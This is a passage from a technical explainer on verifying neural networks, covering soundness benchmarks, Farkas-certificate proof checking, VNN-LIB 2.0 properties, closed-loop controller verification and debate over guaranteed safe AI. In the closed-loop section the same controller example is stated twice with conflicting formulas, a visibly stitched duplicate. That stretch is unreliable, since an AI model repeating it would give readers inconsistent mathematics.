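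The counterexamples were easy to find. Ten of the 13 tools found at least 49 of the 50, while only five proved all 50 true properties. This limits what the benchmark can test, because a verifier never runs the code that computes bounds if its initial attack succeeds, so a bug in that code would not show up.

SoundnessBench avoids this problem by hiding its counterexamples from standard attacks. The 2026 version has two networks and 60 properties. Tools proved 14 of these properties and found valid counterexamples for 45, which leaves one unsettled. In the table, each cell lists proofs, counterexamples and penalties:

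| Tool | SAT ReLU | SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50, 50, 0 | 14, 45, 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50, 50, 0 | 14, 39, 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50, 50, 0 | 14, 13, 8 |
| PyRAT | 39, 50, 0 | 14, 7, 0 |
| CORA | 50, 49, 1 | 14, 0, 0 |
| n2v | 0, 50, 0 | 0, 14, 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31, 34, 14 | 11, 0, 0 |

On SoundnessBench, SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of the hidden counterexamples, but the tool reported no false proofs. NeuralSAT gave perfect answers on SAT ReLU but received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, so a clean result on one benchmark does not guarantee the same on another. α,β-CROWN found the most hidden counterexamples, but its own team designed SoundnessBench.

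### A certificate for one case

An alternative to testing the verifier is to require it to supply a proof that a much simpler program can check. In a case where every phase is fixed, the verifier must show that a linear program has no solution. By Farkas's lemma, whenever there is no solution, some weighted sum of the constraints is an obvious contradiction. The list of weights is called a Farkas certificate.

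In the small network with both neurons active, y equals 2·x1, x1 is at most 1, and a counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5. If we write each constraint with "≤", the weights 1, 2 and 1 give a contradiction:

| Constraint | Weight | Constraint times weight |
|---|---|---|
| y − 2·x1 ≤ 0 | 1 | y − 2·x1 ≤ 0 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 2 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| −y ≤ −2.5 | 1 | −y ≤ −2.5 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

Any solution of the three constraints would also satisfy their sum, which is impossible, so no solution exists.

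Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes a checker for such certificates. Write the constraints as A·v ≤ b, where v lists the variables, and the weights as w. The checker accepts the certificate if it passes three tests:

- no weight is negative
- the variables cancel, so wᵀ·A = 0
- the right-hand side is negative, so wᵀ·b < 0

All the numbers are fractions, so the checker can calculate exactly. It rejects weights that fail a test, no matter how the verifier found them or how much it rounded. Gokavarapu also proves that every linear program with d variables and no solution has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero weights. The example has two variables and uses three weights.

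The same method can also certify a bound. Adding only the first two rows of the table gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property directly in this case. Gokavarapu calls the weights used in this sum an entailment certificate.

### A proof for the whole search

A complete proof needs a certificate for every case in the search. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou. The proof is a tree that copies the verifier's case splits, with a certificate at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases of a neuron and that every certificate is valid.

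These certificates combine only the network's equations and use each variable's upper and lower bounds to derive the contradiction. For the query y ≥ 2.5, the proof has three final cases:

| Case | Combined equation | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
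| both active | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In each case, the left-hand side would have to be 0 but cannot exceed −0.5. This form tolerates small errors in the weights. If rounding leaves a small multiple of another variable in the sum, the checker uses that variable's bounds, and the total usually stays negative.

Marabou can also tighten bounds instead of splitting, and each such step becomes a lemma in the proof. In the Reluplex example, a weighted sum can prove the bound h1 ≥ 0.5. The next step, that neuron 1 must be active, follows from the definition of a ReLU rather than from any linear equation, so the checker needs an additional rule for it. With one such lemma for each neuron, the proof needs no splits, and the last row of the table completes it.

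Isac and colleagues tested this method on ACAS Xu. They report that Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases and that this added little to its running time. The proofs can be extremely large because the number of cases can grow exponentially and Marabou records lemmas as it derives them, including some that the proof may not need. Each lemma also stores a list with one weight per equation.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents an algorithm that removes the lemmas a proof doesn't use. When Marabou closes a case, the algorithm traces the bounds in that case's certificate back to the lemmas that supplied them, much as PICID does. It can delete every lemma it doesn't reach, which also saves memory during the search. A further step removes dependencies the proof doesn't need.

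On average, the best version made the proofs 37 to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut the time to check them by 30 to 88%. It increased verification time by 7 to 20%.

### Checking proofs from different verifiers

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer of the NeuralSAT project, instead uses proofs that record only the tree of phases the verifier explored, not each calculation. Many verifiers split on phases, so several can write proofs in this format. The checker then has to show for itself that every final case has no solution. The proofs are smaller and easier to produce, but the checker does more work and people have to trust a more complicated program.

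A checker can contain bugs too. The original checker for Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. Imandra uses exact arithmetic, and its users can prove theorems about their programs. The researchers used it to prove that their checker accepts only correct proofs. Bugs in Marabou therefore cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

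A correct certificate does not account for rounding in the deployed network. In real arithmetic, the output y' from the beginning of this section stays below 2.5, so an exact checker would rightly accept a proof of that bound, even though a single-precision program may return 3.6. The checker must also receive the network and property that the user meant to verify, because checking the certificate does not detect whether a parser misread the file.

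Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. In principle, the fast bounds that the leading tools compute can be included in such proofs. For example, CROWN's bound y ≤ 3 on the small network is the sum of the two ReLUs' upper lines and the input bound x1 ≤ 1. Gokavarapu points out that verifiers could export the weights in such sums as exact fractions. The difficulty is the number of branches. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 branches per property on average, and a complete proof would need a certificate for every branch it closed.

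## What does a proof about a network leave unproved?

Even a correct proof about the exact program that runs establishes only the property someone wrote down. Some useful properties are hard to write down, and others describe the network accurately but not the situation in which people use it.

### Writing the property down

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 can refer to only one network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it therefore needs special tools to express hyperproperties, which relate several runs of a system. Users must also negate each property themselves, because a VNN-LIB file describes counterexamples.

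Benchmark authors worked around these limits by changing the networks. For a power-grid benchmark, they built sines and cosines into the networks because the format has no trigonometric functions. Others merged two networks into one file to compare them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice, and that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

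In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and mark two of them as equal, or as isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure but may have different weights. It can also refer to hidden neurons, and it must state what type of number the networks use. A user who chooses the type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding.

One property that needs two runs is monotonicity, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output. To test it for x2 in the small network, we take two copies, with inputs (x1, x2) and (x1', x2'), and look for a case where

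x1 = x1', x2 ≤ x2' and y > y'

The inputs (0, −1) and (0, 0) are a counterexample, because y falls from 1 to 0. The property holds for x1, since raising x1 raises both z1 and z2. But a verifier that bounds the two copies separately cannot prove this, because even if it finds the exact range [0, 2] for each output, its lower bound on y' − y is −2.

Bollig gives formulas for two more properties of this kind. A network that decides on loans is fair if any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. A network can meet this definition and still use another feature that is closely correlated with gender. Two classifiers are equivalent on a set of inputs if they always choose the same class there, so a small network could replace a large one on those inputs, but it would make the same mistakes.

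VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this type, both based on ACAS Xu and available only in the new format. On the monotonicity benchmark, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances. On the benchmark with isomorphic networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 properties and refuted the other four, while PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, so the results do not show whether the violations would matter in flight.

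VNN-LIB 2.0 still has no quantifiers. A query tests whether some inputs satisfy all its conditions at once, which is enough for any property that must hold for all inputs. It cannot express "for every output from 0 to 2, there is an input that produces it", which is true of the small network. Bollig's neural network logic can express such statements because it combines "for every" and "there is" with linear inequalities and the condition that a network maps x to y. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide every statement in this logic by replacing each neuron with its two phases, which leaves a decidable formula about real numbers and linear inequalities. Decidability does not make these statements practical to check for large networks.

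### Small regions around chosen examples

A local robustness proof covers one box around one example. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the section on certified training, each pixel value may change by 2/255 in either direction. The box spans at most 4/255 of the range of each of the 3,072 inputs, so it fills at most about 10^−5543 of the space of possible images. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would cover at most 10^−5539 of that space.

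Most of that space is noise that no camera would record, so the problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. But a second photograph of the same dog usually differs from the first by far more than 2/255 in many pixels, and the proof for the first photograph does not apply to it. A certified accuracy of 66% is therefore a statistical result. It suggests that a verifier could prove robustness for about 66% of new images if they resemble the test set, but each image would need its own proof.

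No useful classifier can be robust at every input. Suppose we label inputs of the small network "high" if y is at least 1 and "low" otherwise. At (0.5, 0), y is exactly 1, and moving left by any distance changes the label. Every classifier with continuous outputs and more than one label has such points. A network that gives every image the same label is robust at every input, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network also classifies correctly.

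According to the cersyve proposal, most benchmarks cover either small regions around data samples or only part of the possible states. The cersyve benchmark is an exception, but only for systems with two to six state variables.

### What the inputs stand for

Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a dog", so researchers sometimes use a second network to help specify the property. The cGAN benchmark joins a generator, which produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, to a discriminator, which estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined network takes only five numbers as input, and the proof covers a continuous range of realistic images instead of a box of pixel changes. But it covers only images that the generator can produce, and the two networks can be consistent without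 either being correct about distance.

Text has the same difficulty. The safeNLP benchmark was proposed partly because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines when a user asks. Each of its input sets is a box around rewordings of one sentence. The proposers made the rewordings by altering characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite whole sentences.

The box only roughly approximates the set of all sentences with this meaning. In two dimensions, if the rewordings lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which may correspond to an unrelated sentence or to none. The benchmark's boxes have 30 dimensions, so each has more than a billion corners, and the rewordings lie at few of them, if any.

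The property is also one-sided. Each of the 1,080 instances tests whether the classifier accepts everything in a box around a sentence it should accept, so a classifier that accepted every sentence in the language would pass them all.

### A network in a loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the two aircraft, to check whether the system prevents collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the cells that lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Even with these favourable assumptions, they found encounters in which the original networks failed to prevent a collision.

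In such a loop, the controller reads the current state x and outputs a command N(x). The plant, which is the physical system under control, then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. A verifier can enclose the states after one step, use that set as the input to the next step, and continue. The difficulty is that errors can build up. Suppose the state starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs N(x) = 0.5·x, and the new state is

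x' = x − N(x)

Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs N(x) = −0.5x, and the next state is x' = x + N(x). The true state halves at every step. If the verifier bounds the controller and the plant separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 for N(x) and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 for x'. After ten steps its range has grown to about ±58, while the true range has shrunk to about ±0.001. Verifiers avoid this by keeping N(x) as an expression in x, so that the terms can cancel, but some error remains for nonlinear dynamics.

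Whether a neural-network control system ever reaches a target set is undecidable if there is no limit on the number of steps, as it is for networks that run on their own output. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove this even for a plant that only turns the command into the next state. Their network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It simulates a program with two counters, which can add 1, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The inputs are the current line and the two counters, the outputs are their next values, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The system reaches the target set exactly when the program stops.

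Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem is semi-decidable for plants that a certain kind of automaton can describe, including some models of adaptive cruise control. A search will eventually find an unsafe state if the system can reach one, but it may run forever if the system is safe.

Many safe systems can nevertheless be proved safe for unlimited time. It is enough to find a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system never leaves in a single step. In the example, the interval from −1 to 1 is such a set, because halving a number in it gives another number in it. Checking the single step is an ordinary verification problem, and the cersyve benchmark consists of such checks. Its files combine the controller, the certificate and the system's dynamics in one network. In another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, the drone's dynamics are themselves a small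 network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs are about the approximation.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, tests verifiers on controllers in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, nearly all limited to between 0.4 and 40 simulated seconds. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, which has a curved speed limit. Simulations of it by the tool CORA looked stable, but the set of possible states CORA computed grew uncontrollably.

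One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises the pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous piece of advice. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending. The property is that the vertical gap stays above 100 feet for the next ten seconds, whichever of several permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. To simplify the task, tools could assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always the worst. CORA and CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, agreed on every case:

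| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The last two rows do not show that the networks gave bad advice. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulls up at once. At a descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, every permitted starting height leads to a violation. The property is also stricter than avoiding a collision, because the two aircraft stay at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally throughout the ten seconds.

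Results can also depend on seemingly minor details of the model. Three tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within the required angles if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as updating continuously and found a violation.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal proof to support the safety of much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, argues that testing cannot give enough assurance for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. It proposes an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification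 within that model.

VerticalCAS already has all three parts on a small scale. Its equations of motion and list of pilot responses are the world model, the 100-foot rule is the specification, and CORA is one of the verifiers.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof guarantees something about symbols, and that it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. He sees no prospect of an adequate model for the threats that cause most concern. For example, nobody can calculate what an arbitrary DNA sequence would do to a human body.

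Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that their guarantees are explicitly relative to a model, and that the model can include uncertainty about the world. The model can allow a range of behaviours, and the proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. However, the VerticalCAS results show that a property can fail when the model allows more behaviours. A model that allows every permitted pilot response is more believable than one that always assumes the middle response, but at 22.5 feet per second the property holds only in the less believable one.

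Scale is a second point of dispute, since the controllers in ARCH-COMP are tiny compared with a language model. Supporters answer that nobody has to verify the large network itself. It could propose a plan or write a program, and a verifier could check the result before anyone uses it. This would avoid the limits of neural network verification but still require a world model and a specification.

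Supporters also expect AI to help build all three parts, but Dickson doubts that this help will come before the dangers do. An AI system wrote most of the verifier Vibecheck in two months, which is evidence that AI can already speed up work on the third part. For the other two, the closed-loop competition still has no standard format, and its organisers distribute the specifications as a plain text file.
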